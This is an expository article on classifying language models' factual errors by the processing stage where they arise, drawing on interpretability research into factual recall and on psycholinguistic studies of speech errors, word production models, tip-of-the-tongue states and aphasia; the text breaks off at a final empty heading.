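# Classifying language models' factual errors by the stage at which they arise

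## How does a language model arrive at a factual answer?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a very large body of text sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that govern its calculations. When the model answers a question without consulting a document, the facts in its answer have to come from these parameters. Some answers contain factual errors, which are statements that contradict established facts about the world. Researchers increasingly study where in the model's processing these errors arise.

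Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". The model may never have stored the correct answer, "Canberra", in its parameters during training (a missing fact). It may have stored the answer but failed to retrieve it for this question (a retrieval failure). It may have retrieved "Canberra" but chosen a competing answer (a selection failure), or it may have had the right meaning but put it in the wrong words (an expression failure).

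An accuracy score cannot separate these cases, because it compares only the written answer with the correct one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) objects that standard factuality tests count absent and inaccessible facts alike. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, gives the example of an error about the date of Joe Biden's inauguration, which could come from thin coverage in the training data or from a failure to retrieve information that the data did contain. The survey's two explanations omit a
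third, that a fact can occur in the training data without being stored in the parameters, so only a test on the model itself can show that it holds a fact.

No standard classification sorts errors by the step at which they arise within a single answer. Most existing schemes classify "hallucinations" in other ways. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use the word for content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without reliable grounding. They trace its causes to three phases of a model's life: data, training and use. Ambiguous prompts and the choice of tokens both belong to the last phase, so a retrieval failure and a selection failure would probably fall into the same category. They describe the categories as their own synthesis of the literature and let them overlap. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large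 Language Models*, defines hallucination as plausible but false or fabricated content and classifies it by what it conflicts with: the user's input, the training data or reality. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reviews several more taxonomies, each of which divides errors differently. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, come closer to a classification by stage because they separate errors of enrichment from errors of extraction, but understanding those terms requires an account of how a model recalls a fact correctly.

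### From a question to a token

Text enters the model as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, who built an interface that shows a model's internals to non-specialists. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each token position keeps a running state, called the residual stream, and every layer updates that state by adding to it. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

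hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the state after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention component adds, and mₗ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Because the state is a sum, an experimenter can delete or replace a single term and see the effect on the answer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each of a layer's many attention heads compares a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at each available position, converts the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of content from those positions to the receiving state. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing information, and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts.

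In a model that writes from left to right, an attention mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. When the subject comes first, as in "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" is computed without the words "owned by", so it has to be usable for questions of any kind. Diffusion language models fill in masked text without that restriction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that their first layer already mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's state, and that letting the subject's tokens attend only to the relation preserved 84% of the effect of full attention.

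After the last layer, the final readout, or unembedding, uses a matrix W_U to convert the state at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, while sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, greedy decoding would give Canberra every time and sampling would give Sydney in about three runs out of ten. Such an error reflects the margin between the two scores and isn't evidence that the model lacks the fact.

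Experiments on recall usually examine only the first token of the answer. A token is a unit of text and can be a fragment of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington". The first token influences everything the model writes afterwards, so a wrong one can commit the model to a wrong answer.

### Reading and changing the internal state

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate state hₗ by the matrix W_U, which normally acts only after the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. When Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third for the state at the token "Tower" in layer 20.

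Such lists need careful interpretation, especially in early layers, where the state may not yet have the format that the readout requires. A tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, fitted so that the result resembles the model's final output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses a tuned lens for this reason, and reports that early layers favour very frequent tokens, which later layers replace with rarer ones that suit the context. A common word at the top of an early list may therefore be a statistical default rather than a sign that the model was about to give that answer. Barez and colleagues warn that the tuned lens can hide the steps in between because it is trained to match the final output.

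A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict some property. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) used one to identify which relation a sentence expresses, such as parent and child. They stopped the model just before it wrote the second of two names, recorded what each attention head was adding at that point, and trained a linear probe on five examples of each of five relations. The probe was right on about 90% of new sentences in all four models they tried, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe can also succeed through its own capacity to learn, so researchers usually retrain it on random labels and measure how much of the accuracy remains.

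Patching changes the computation instead of reading it. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in", answer "Paris") and a target prompt ("The Colosseum is in", answer "Rome"). The experimenter then runs the target prompt again, replacing the state at one layer and position with the state from the source run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce it in that context. When Lincroft and colleagues patched in the layer-20 state at "Tower", the model's answer about the Colosseum became "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" above "Paris" in that state, so its top token did not predict the patch's effect.

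### Why information in the model may go unused

The logit lens and the probe show that information is recoverable from a state, but not that the rest of the computation uses it. Attention may never carry the information to the position where the answer forms, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and later layers may not use it. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the property in question.

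*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), for example, examines image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could accurately read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but those states had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the object states did influence the answer but probes read the count from them poorly, so a probe's failure to find information does not prove that it is absent.

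Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truth in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's state into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few simpler components. They then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the shared features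 changed 12% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, so the probe-only features do affect the answer, but less. The size of the gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds relations that a linear method can read in all four models it examines, but in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, intervening on them often had little effect on the words produced.

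*From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures part of this gap by comparing how well a probe and the model's own readout predict the correct next token from the same layer's state. When the probe does better, the layer holds information about the token that the readout does not yet express.

If a probe recovers "Canberra" from a model that wrote "Sydney", the fact is present in the model in some form. But the error is a selection failure only if the model had reached "Canberra" as its answer and then lost it, which the probe alone cannot establish. Establishing this requires an intervention that changes the model's internal state and tests whether its answer changes. A changed answer shows that the state matters, but an unchanged answer doesn't rule this out, because the model may have another copy of the information or another way to reach it.

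### Three steps of factual recall

Most later work starts from the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), which are now old and small. Each prompt gave a subject and a relation, and the model had to supply the attribute. For example, the correct continuation of "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

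To find out in which layers information reaches the last position, they blocked attention from that position to selected earlier words, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. From these and further experiments, they inferred that the models arrive at an answer in three steps.

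Recall begins at the last token of the subject, whose state comes to encode the subject's attributes. The logit lens decodes GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of 48 into tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this enrichment, Geva and colleagues calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, compared with about 4% for the plain average of the subject's initial token vectors in GPT-2. Cancelling the early MLPs' updates cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%, which suggests that the early MLPs are the main source of the attributes.

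Next, information about the relation passes to the last position. This happens before the subject's attributes arrive there, so the state already reflects what kind of attribute would complete the sentence.

Attention heads in the upper layers then extract one particular attribute from the enriched subject and add it at the last position. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update had the eventual answer as its top token. Blocking attention to the subject reduced this to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention update, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent item.

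The evidence has limitations, some of which Geva and colleagues point out. The enrichment scores depend on the logit lens, which only approximates what a state contains. Blocking attention in a few layers does not remove information that already moved between positions in earlier layers. Nearly a third of the correct answers showed no extraction by attention under their criterion, so the three steps describe a common route to an answer but may not be the only one.

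### What later experiments confirm and revise

The order of events has held up well. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested it by patching in four newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. For example, while a model is completing "The capital of France is", copying in the last-position state from a prompt about the language of France should produce "French" once the relation controls the answer. Copying from a prompt about the capital of Japan should produce "Tokyo" once the entity does. The relation gained control 10 to 16 layers before the entity when control meant success in more than 40% of cases. At a 50% threshold, the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, but the order was the same in every model. Most of the eight prompt families concern word forms and opposites, so the result covers more than facts but tests facts less thoroughly than the headline numbers suggest.

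Agarwal also found that the model has the information it needs at the entity's token long before that information reaches the last position, where the answer forms. In early layers, patching the state at the entity's token changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while patching the last position changed it in about 2% of cases. In late layers, the pattern reversed.

It has been harder to determine where the facts are stored. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can give the right answer. They used 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In Llama, the subject's state was typically ready after about five of 32 layers. No single layer was enough. The sets averaged about six steps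 in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector, and they often skipped layers, as in 79% of Qwen's cases. For about 80% of facts, the search also found a longer alternative set deeper in the model. It is unknown whether the model uses these alternatives in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading.

The components that matter most for recalling facts also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that factual associations in Qwen-type models concentrate more in attention. Geva and colleagues had already seen hints of this in GPT-2, where the parameters of some attention head linked the subject directly to the answer in 30% of extraction events. According to Popovič and Färber's summary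 of the newer view, several mechanisms act at the subject, the relation and the last position, and their contributions add up. Failing to find a fact in one layer therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

Models also store more than one answer for many facts, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which was Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) traces the influence of a year placed at the start of prompts about such facts, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year acts partly by changing the subject's internal state so that it favours the club for that year, and partly through a direct path to the last position, where upper MLPs turn it into a preference for an answer. Most prompts use both routes. For facts of this kind, retrieving an answer already involves choosing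 among stored alternatives, so retrieval failures are harder to distinguish from selection failures than the Canberra example suggests.

Geva, Hochman, Niwa and their colleagues all analyzed only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their results describe successful recall in fairly small open models. It is a reasonable hypothesis that an error arises when one of these steps fails, but it needs evidence from wrong answers.

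## What do slips of the tongue show about how people produce words?

Psychologists have long used speech errors to work out the steps by which people produce words. Someone who says "sword" when they mean "arrow" has chosen the wrong word, while someone who says "par cark" for "car park" has chosen the right words but swapped their first sounds. Word errors and sound errors follow different rules, which led researchers to treat choosing a word and building its form as separate steps.

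A slip of the tongue is a departure from what the speaker meant to say, so it differs from an error of knowledge. A person who says that a flood forced a town to "evaporate" may have slipped, or may believe that "evaporate" means to leave a dangerous place. In the second case, the speaker produced the intended word, so the error is not evidence about how people produce words.

### How researchers collect slips

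The philologist Rudolf Meringer and the psychiatrist Carl Mayer published the first systematic collection of slips in 1895. *Speech Errors in Language Production* (Bencini, 2025) traces modern research on slips to the linguist Victoria Fromkin and the psycholinguist Merrill Garrett, who argued in the 1970s and 1980s that slips show how people represent and use language. Collectors of that period wrote down the slips they heard in daily life, often over many years. Fromkin's collection is now a searchable online database.

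Slips are rare. Levelt (1993) cites a count by Garnham and colleagues, who found 86 wrongly selected words and 105 other slips in a spoken corpus of 200,000 words, or about one slip per thousand words. Levelt estimates the active vocabulary of an educated adult at about 30,000 words, although the true figure could be half or double that.

People who collect slips of the tongue can record only what they notice, and listeners tend to repair what they hear. Zuraw (2017), in *Speech errors*, describes two ways this distorts the collections. First, people tend to hear an ambiguous sound as whichever sound makes a real word. When Ganong (1980) played the same unclear consonant before "-ash" and "-ask", listeners tended to report "dash" and "task". Collections may therefore contain too many slips that form real words. Second, listeners miss partial errors. In laboratory recordings of tongue movements,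 an utterance that sounded like "cop cop" could still contain a tongue-tip movement left over from the intended "top". A collector would record one sound replacing another, although the speaker had blended two movements.

Audio recordings reduce these problems because researchers can replay them and classify the errors by stricter rules. Experiments avoid some of these problems by fixing the intended words in advance. In the SLIP procedure, which Baars, Motley and MacKay introduced in 1975, participants silently read word pairs such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", then have to say "barn door" aloud. The earlier pairs set up a pattern of *d* followed by *b*, and some participants say "darn bore". The task is less realistic than ordinary speech because participants read the words and do not have to find them from a meaning.

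### Word errors and sound errors follow different rules

In a word substitution, a word from outside the sentence replaces the intended one. The wrong word usually resembles the intended word in meaning, as with "sword" for "arrow", or in sound, as with "it was like an epitome" for "epiphany". In a word exchange, two words in the sentence swap places. Bock and Levelt (1994) give the example "wheels on meals" for "meals on wheels", and Garrett recorded "this spring has a seat in it" for "this seat has a spring in it".

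When speakers exchange two words, the words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. They can be far apart, though usually within one clause, and they show little or no tendency to sound alike or to be related in meaning. When speakers exchange two sounds, the words containing them need not share a part of speech, but they are usually close together. The sounds tend to be similar and to come from the same position in the syllable. According to Zuraw, 207 of the 211 sound exchanges in Garrett's 1975 data involved sounds from the same syllable position.

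Counts from a collection of slips at MIT show that similarity strongly affects which sounds replace each other. Speakers replaced *r* with *l* 86 times and *l* with *r* 67 times, while many pairs of dissimilar consonants never replaced each other. For most pairs, replacements were about equally common in both directions. One exception was *s*, which speakers replaced with *sh* 68 times, while they replaced *sh* with *s* 33 times.

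Garrett proposed that the two kinds of exchange happen at different points in planning. Early on, the speaker has words and their grammatical roles but not yet their sounds, so nouns can trade places with other nouns across a whole clause. Later, the speaker fills in the sounds of the next few words, so neighbouring sounds can trade places regardless of the grammar of the words they belong to.

Some slips show the order of these steps. A speaker who meant "they must be too tight for you" said "you must be too tight for them". The exchange came before the step that gives the pronoun its form, because swapping the finished words would have produced "for they". In "she's already trunked two packs", for "packed two trunks", the stems moved but the past-tense and plural endings stayed where the grammar required them.

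Sound exchanges also suggest that speakers assemble even familiar words from parts. Suppose someone means to say "rust and lime" but picks up the *l* too early. In the workbench model, which Zuraw associates with Shattuck-Hufnagel, the *l* is then used up and only the *r* remains for the second word, so the speaker says "lust and rhyme". The first mistake thus causes the second, which explains why full exchanges are more common than they would be if the two mistakes were independent.

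In English and German, the two sounds involved in an error usually belong to different words. Berg and Abd-El-Jawad (1996) found that errors in Jordanian Arabic more often occur within a single word and less often involve sounds in the same syllable position, as when *burdgaan* ("orange") becomes *burgdaan*. They suggest that speakers take longer to give an Arabic word its syllable structure, because they have to combine a root of consonants with a separate pattern of vowels. The contrast between word errors and sound errors is good evidence for separate steps, but the rules of the later step depend partly on how a language builds its words.

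### Levelt's model: from concept to lemma to form

Researchers largely agree on the outline of word production. In *Word Production*, Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim write that a person naming a picture identifies the object, determines its name and says it, and that controversy begins with the details. The most influential detailed account is Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer's *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (1999). It has to explain how people prepare two or three words a second with so few mistakes.

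In this theory, a speaker who sees a cat first activates the concept CAT. Activation spreads to the lemma *cat*, which is the word as a unit of meaning and grammar. The lemma marks *cat* as a noun, and in a language such as Italian it would also specify the noun's gender, but it contains no sounds. The speaker selects one lemma and then begins form encoding, the stage that builds the chosen word's sounds. This stage retrieves the word's morphemes (its smallest meaningful parts), then the sounds /k/, /æ/ and /t/, and arranges the sounds into syllables. Finally, it retrieves a motor program for each syllable to guide the mouth.

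Speakers build a word's syllables each time they say it, because the syllables depend on the neighbouring words. In "they escort us", most speakers attach the *t* of "escort" to "us", giving *es-cor-tus*. A stored pronunciation of "escort" would have the wrong syllables for that sentence.

Lemmas compete for selection. At each small step of time, the chance that the speaker selects the target lemma *m*, having not yet done so, is its share of the total activation:

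P(select *m* in this step) = a(*m*) / Σ a(*i*)

Here a(*m*) is the activation of the target lemma, and the sum is over all competing lemmas, including the target. Suppose *cat* has an activation of 3 and *dog* and *rat* have 1 each. The ratio is 3/5, or 0.6, and if it stayed constant the speaker would need about 1.7 steps on average. If an experimenter prints the word "dog" across the picture and this raises *dog* to 3, the ratio falls to 3/7, or 0.43, and the average wait rises to 2.3 steps. The rule was designed to account for such delays in naming experiments.

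A strong competitor therefore slows the speaker down, but does not by itself produce a wrong word. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, describes WEAVER++, the computer implementation of the theory, as a network of associations and a set of rules. Activation spreads through the network automatically, while the rules select items that fit the task, such as the lemma linked to the concept the speaker means to express. A wrong selection requires some lapse in checking that the item fits.

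The 1999 theory also strictly separates its two main stages. Only a selected lemma activates its form, and activation does not flow back from the sounds to affect which lemma the speaker selects.

### Dell's model: activation in both directions

Gary Dell's 1986 theory, and the picture-naming models that he and his colleagues later developed from it, also choose a word before its sounds. Activation, however, flows in both directions throughout. The naming model has three layers of nodes, for semantic features, words and sounds. Each node updates its activation at every time step:

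A_j(t) = (1 − q) · A_j(t − 1) + Σ w_ij · A_i(t − 1) + noise

The first term is the activation the node retains after decay at rate *q*. The second adds the activation from each connected node *i*, multiplied by the strength of the connection, *w*. The random noise causes the model's errors. In the version Foygel and Dell published in 2000, every connection between features and words has strength *s*, and every connection between words and sounds has strength *p*.

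In a small example of the rule, the picture of a cat activates three features, FELINE, MEOWING and ANIMAL, at 10 units each. The word *cat* connects to all three, *dog* and *rat* connect only to ANIMAL, and *hat* connects to none. Here *q* is 0.5, *s* and *p* are each 0.1, and there is no noise. These values are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not fitted to any speaker.

After one step, *cat* has 0.1 × 30 = 3 units, while *dog* and *rat* have 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit each. At the second step the words activate their sounds. *Cat* and *rat* share /æ/ and /t/, so these two sounds reach 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, while each sound of *dog* reaches only 0.1. At the third step the sounds send activation back:

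- *rat*: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.89
- *dog*: 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.83

| Step | cat | rat | dog | hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

After eight steps, the model selects the most active word, here *cat*. *Rat* is now more active than *dog*, although both are equally close in meaning to *cat*, and *hat* is active only because it sounds like *cat*. The selected word then receives a new burst of activation. After eight more steps, the model selects the most active first consonant, vowel and final consonant.

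Weakening either set of connections makes errors more likely, because noise can more easily overturn a small lead. If *s* falls to 0.05, *cat* leads *dog* by 1 unit after the first step instead of 2, so noise more often makes the model choose a wrong word. If *p* falls instead, the model tends to choose the right word but then a wrong sound, which may give a non-word such as "dat". According to *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors*, weak semantic connections are broadly associated with word errors, and weak phonological connections mainly with non-words.

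Researchers cannot always tell from a recorded error which step failed. A person might say "hat" for "cat" because the word *hat* won the first competition, or because the model correctly chose *cat* and then replaced /k/ with /h/. Researchers therefore estimate *s* and *p* from a person's whole distribution of responses. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* lists six types of response in the model: correct, semantic ("dog"), formal ("hat"), mixed ("rat"), unrelated and non-word. The model cannot produce silence, so when a person says nothing, the analysis divides that response among the five types of error in proportion to how often the person made each one. This is a considerable simplification, since silence may have other causes.

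### Do sounds influence the choice of word?

The two models agree on most of the sequence but disagree about feedback from sounds to words. Speakers make mixed errors, such as saying "rat" for "cat", more often than they would if similarity in meaning and similarity in sound contributed independently. Dell's model predicts this because shared sounds send activation back to *rat* before the speaker has settled on a word, as the table shows. Without feedback, *rat* and *dog* would have equal activation at every step.

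Levelt and colleagues could explain the same errors by a check that speakers make before talking. A mixed error resembles the target in both meaning and sound, so the speaker is less likely to notice it. On this account, the production system makes no extra mixed errors, but more of them are spoken.

The two explanations also account differently for the bias towards real words. Sound errors turn "long rice" into "wrong lice", where both results are words, more often than they turn "log ripe" into "rog lipe". If the bias comes from feedback, the sounds of a real word strengthen that word's node, which strengthens the sounds in turn, while a non-word has no node to strengthen its sounds. If speakers check their words before saying them, the bias arises because they catch non-words more easily. Baars, Motley and MacKay found evidence for a check: the bias disappeared when the items around the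 test pair were all non-words, which suggests that speakers check for real words only when doing so suits the task.

Zuraw describes an experiment by Humphreys (2002) that tried to distinguish between the explanations by looking at each half of an exchange. "Dean beak" can become "bean deek", in which only the first item is a word, and "deal bead" can become "beel deed", in which only the second is. The first pattern occurred 51 times per thousand responses and the second 20. If the first wrong sound causes the second, as in the workbench model, feedback should favour real words mainly in the first position. A check of the whole phrase should catch a non-word equally well in either position. The result therefore supports feedback, although a check that gave more weight to the first word could produce the same difference.

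The experiments do not rule out either process. Speakers clearly check their speech internally, and feedback explains some details better than such a check does.

### Caramazza's case against the lemma

In *How many levels of processing are there in lexical access?* (1997), Alfonso Caramazza argued against the assumption in Levelt's model that a separate lemma stands between a word's meaning and its form. In his alternative, the Independent Network model, a word's meaning directly activates its spoken and written forms, which are separate, and another network holds grammatical information.

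His argument rested largely on people whose brain damage affected only one kind of output. Two patients, RGB and HW, gave semantically related wrong words when they named pictures aloud, but not in writing. They also understood the words. If speaking and writing begin from the same lemma, a fault in selecting it should produce semantic errors in both.

A defender of the lemma can place the fault later, in the connections from lemmas to spoken forms, but must then explain why failing to reach the right form produces a related word instead of silence or a distorted sound. This could happen if related words that the speaker did not select have also partly activated their forms. That assumption fits Dell's model more easily than the 1999 version of Levelt's, where only a selected lemma can activate a form.

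Caramazza and Michele Miozzo added evidence from Italian speakers who could not produce a word they knew. These speakers could sometimes report the word's first sound without its grammatical gender, or its gender without its first sound. If speakers retrieve gender with the lemma and sounds only afterwards, those who know the first sound should also know the gender. Roelofs, Meyer and Levelt replied in 1998 that a speaker can select a lemma without retrieving its gender, which is needed only when another word has to agree with it. This reply makes the lemma compatible with the findings, but it makes the theory harder to test, because failing to retrieve a word's gender is no longer evidence of failing to retrieve its lemma.

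Measurements of brain activity offer some support for the order Levelt proposed. Van Turennout, Hagoort and Brown (1998) found that Dutch speakers had access to a noun's gender about 40 milliseconds before its first sound. But two networks working in parallel at different speeds could produce the same gap, so the result does not establish that speakers must pass through a lemma.

The dispute is about what lies between a word's meaning and its form. Caramazza's model still separates a word's meaning from its sounds, and errors can still arise between the two. But it has no single grammatical unit that every spoken or written word must pass through.

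### Words on the tip of the tongue

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a speaker feels sure they know a word but cannot produce it. In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill induced this state in the laboratory by reading students the definitions of rare words. One definition, for "sextant", described a navigational instrument for measuring angles. Some students who could not find the word thought of words with related meanings, such as "compass", and others thought of words with similar sounds, such as "secant" or "sextet". Students in this state guessed the first letter of the missing word correctly 57% of the time.

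A speaker in a tip-of-the-tongue state has the word's meaning and part of its form, but not enough to say it. *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, a review, interprets this to mean that the speaker has activated the lemma but failed to retrieve the sounds. Correctly recalled first letters show that the failure is often partial. On Caramazza's view, which does without lemmas, the same state could arise when the meaning activates the spoken form too weakly.

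Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991 that tip-of-the-tongue states occur when the connections between a word and its sounds are weak. In their account, connections weaken with age and when a speaker uses a word rarely or has not used it recently. This affects sounds more than meanings. Many semantic features connect to the word "sextant", so losing one connection matters little, but each of its sounds depends on few connections from the word and may receive too little activation if one is weak. The account explains why rare words and people's names are especially hard to retrieve, and why older adults have tip-of-the-tongue states more often.

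Burke and colleagues argue that people first fail to retrieve the target word because its connections are weak, and that a similar word, such as "secant", then comes to mind because it shares the sounds that did become active. An older explanation is that the wrong word comes to mind first and blocks the right one.

Researchers can test these ideas with prompts. *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* reports that giving speakers the first sound or syllable of the word often resolves the tip-of-the-tongue state. In a model with two-way connections, the supplied sound sends activation back to the word, which then passes more to the remaining sounds. A prompt that works shows that the speaker had stored the word, but a failed prompt is harder to interpret, because the word may be stored with a connection too weak for one sound to make up the difference.

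### What brain damage separates

Studying people with aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, is another way to test whether choosing a word and building its form are distinct. The strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which one person has lost the ability to choose words but can still build their forms, while another shows the reverse. A single patient who is worse at one task is weaker evidence, because that task might be harder.

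Two patients illustrate the contrast. JCU, whom Howard and Orchard-Lisle described in 1984, often accepted a related word as the name of a picture. Hearing the first sound of the correct name helped her, but a misleading sound could lead her to say a related wrong word. When she was shown a picture of a tiger and given the cue "l", she said "lion". She seemed to have trouble using meaning to settle on one word. EST, whom Kay and Ellis described in 1987, understood words much better. He could show that he knew what an object was, but often could not retrieve the whole form of its name and produced approximations to it.

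In Dell's model, weak semantic connections produce a pattern like JCU's, and weak phonological connections produce one like EST's. *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia* shows how researchers sort the errors they use to calculate these strengths. For a picture of a cat, "dog", "pet", "tabby" and "whiskers" all count as semantic errors, while "tat", "at" and "scat" count as phonological ones. The difference between JCU's and EST's patterns is evidence that semantic and phonological processes are separable, but it does not show that one finishes before the other begins, because the two sets of connections could also be damaged separately in a fully interactive network.

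A patient who cannot name a cat may have lost the word, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia* distinguishes these as deficits of storage and deficits of access. The prevailing hypothesis is that aphasia after a stroke is a problem of access. Researchers usually infer an access deficit when a person finds a word on one day but not another, or finds it after a prompt, since a lost word should be missing every time.

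Access can fail in more than one way. *Treatment of the Linguistic and Temporal Components of Lexical Activation* describes a test in which people name a picture after waiting five seconds instead of one. Some become more accurate, which suggests that activation was spreading too slowly. Others become less accurate, which suggests that activation was decaying too fast. A third group does not change, possibly because both problems are present and offset each other. The three groups might have made the same errors if they had been tested only with the short delay.

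### How speakers catch their own errors

Speakers notice many of their slips, some of them before saying them. Roelofs reviews several signs of this internal monitoring. Speakers can break off within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an error, too soon to have heard it and reacted. They also detect errors when loud noise covers their voices. In Motley, Camden and Baars's experiment, participants made fewer sound exchanges when the result would have been a taboo word, yet their skin responses on those trials were stronger, which suggests they had detected the word and held it back.

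Levelt proposes that speakers catch their own errors with the same system they use to understand other people. An external loop processes their speech as they hear it, and an internal loop processes the planned sounds before they speak. In Roelofs's version, the monitor compares the word the speaker selected with the word the comprehension system recognizes. If the speaker intended CAT and the comprehension system recognizes *dog* through the internal loop, the mismatch signals an error.

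In 2011, Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed a different mechanism, in which a monitor detects errors from conflict between candidates within the production process itself. When Dell's model selects a word after eight steps, the monitor takes the difference in activation between the two leading words. It does the same for the sounds after the next eight steps. A small difference means high conflict, and if the conflict exceeds a criterion, the monitor treats the selection as an error.

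In the example above, *cat* had 0.72 units and *rat* 0.42, a wide gap of 0.30. If noise had brought them to 0.50 and 0.52, the model would have selected *rat* with a gap of only 0.02, and the monitor would probably have rejected it. The monitor uses the size of the gap, without any information about which word is correct, so it can also reject a correct word that won narrowly, and it will miss a wrong word that won by a wide margin.

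Evidence from aphasia first suggested that people might not rely on comprehension to detect their own speech errors. Some patients understand speech well but fail to notice their errors, while others understand it poorly but do notice them. Nozari and colleagues also found that patients with stronger semantic connections were better at detecting semantic errors, and that the same relationship held for phonological connections and errors. The conflict account predicts this, because weak connections leave only small gaps in activation between competing candidates on correct trials as well as on errors, which makes conflict a less informative signal of error.

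Roelofs objects that the dissociation is compatible with monitoring through comprehension. Self-monitoring requires comparison as well as comprehension, and damage could affect either one. The internal loop also receives its input directly from the production system, while speech from others arrives through the ears. He adds supporting evidence from a study by Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt, in which participants silently decided whether a picture's name contained a given sound. Their speed depended on the point at which the word becomes distinct from all others in the language, which is known to affect how listeners recognize words. That point did not affect how fast they named the pictures aloud.

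That experiment shows that people can inspect inner speech through comprehension, and Nozari and colleagues accept that people do so when silent. It is still unclear whether people also do so by default while talking. In a reply to Roelofs, *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, Nozari emphasized that Levelt had described self-monitoring as attending to one's own speech much as one attends to someone else's. Roelofs answered in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* that the defining feature of his account is the use of the comprehension system, not conscious or deliberate attention. Speakers may well use both mechanisms, since even in the conflict account they monitor overt speech through comprehension.

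### Substitutions and repairs in recorded conversation

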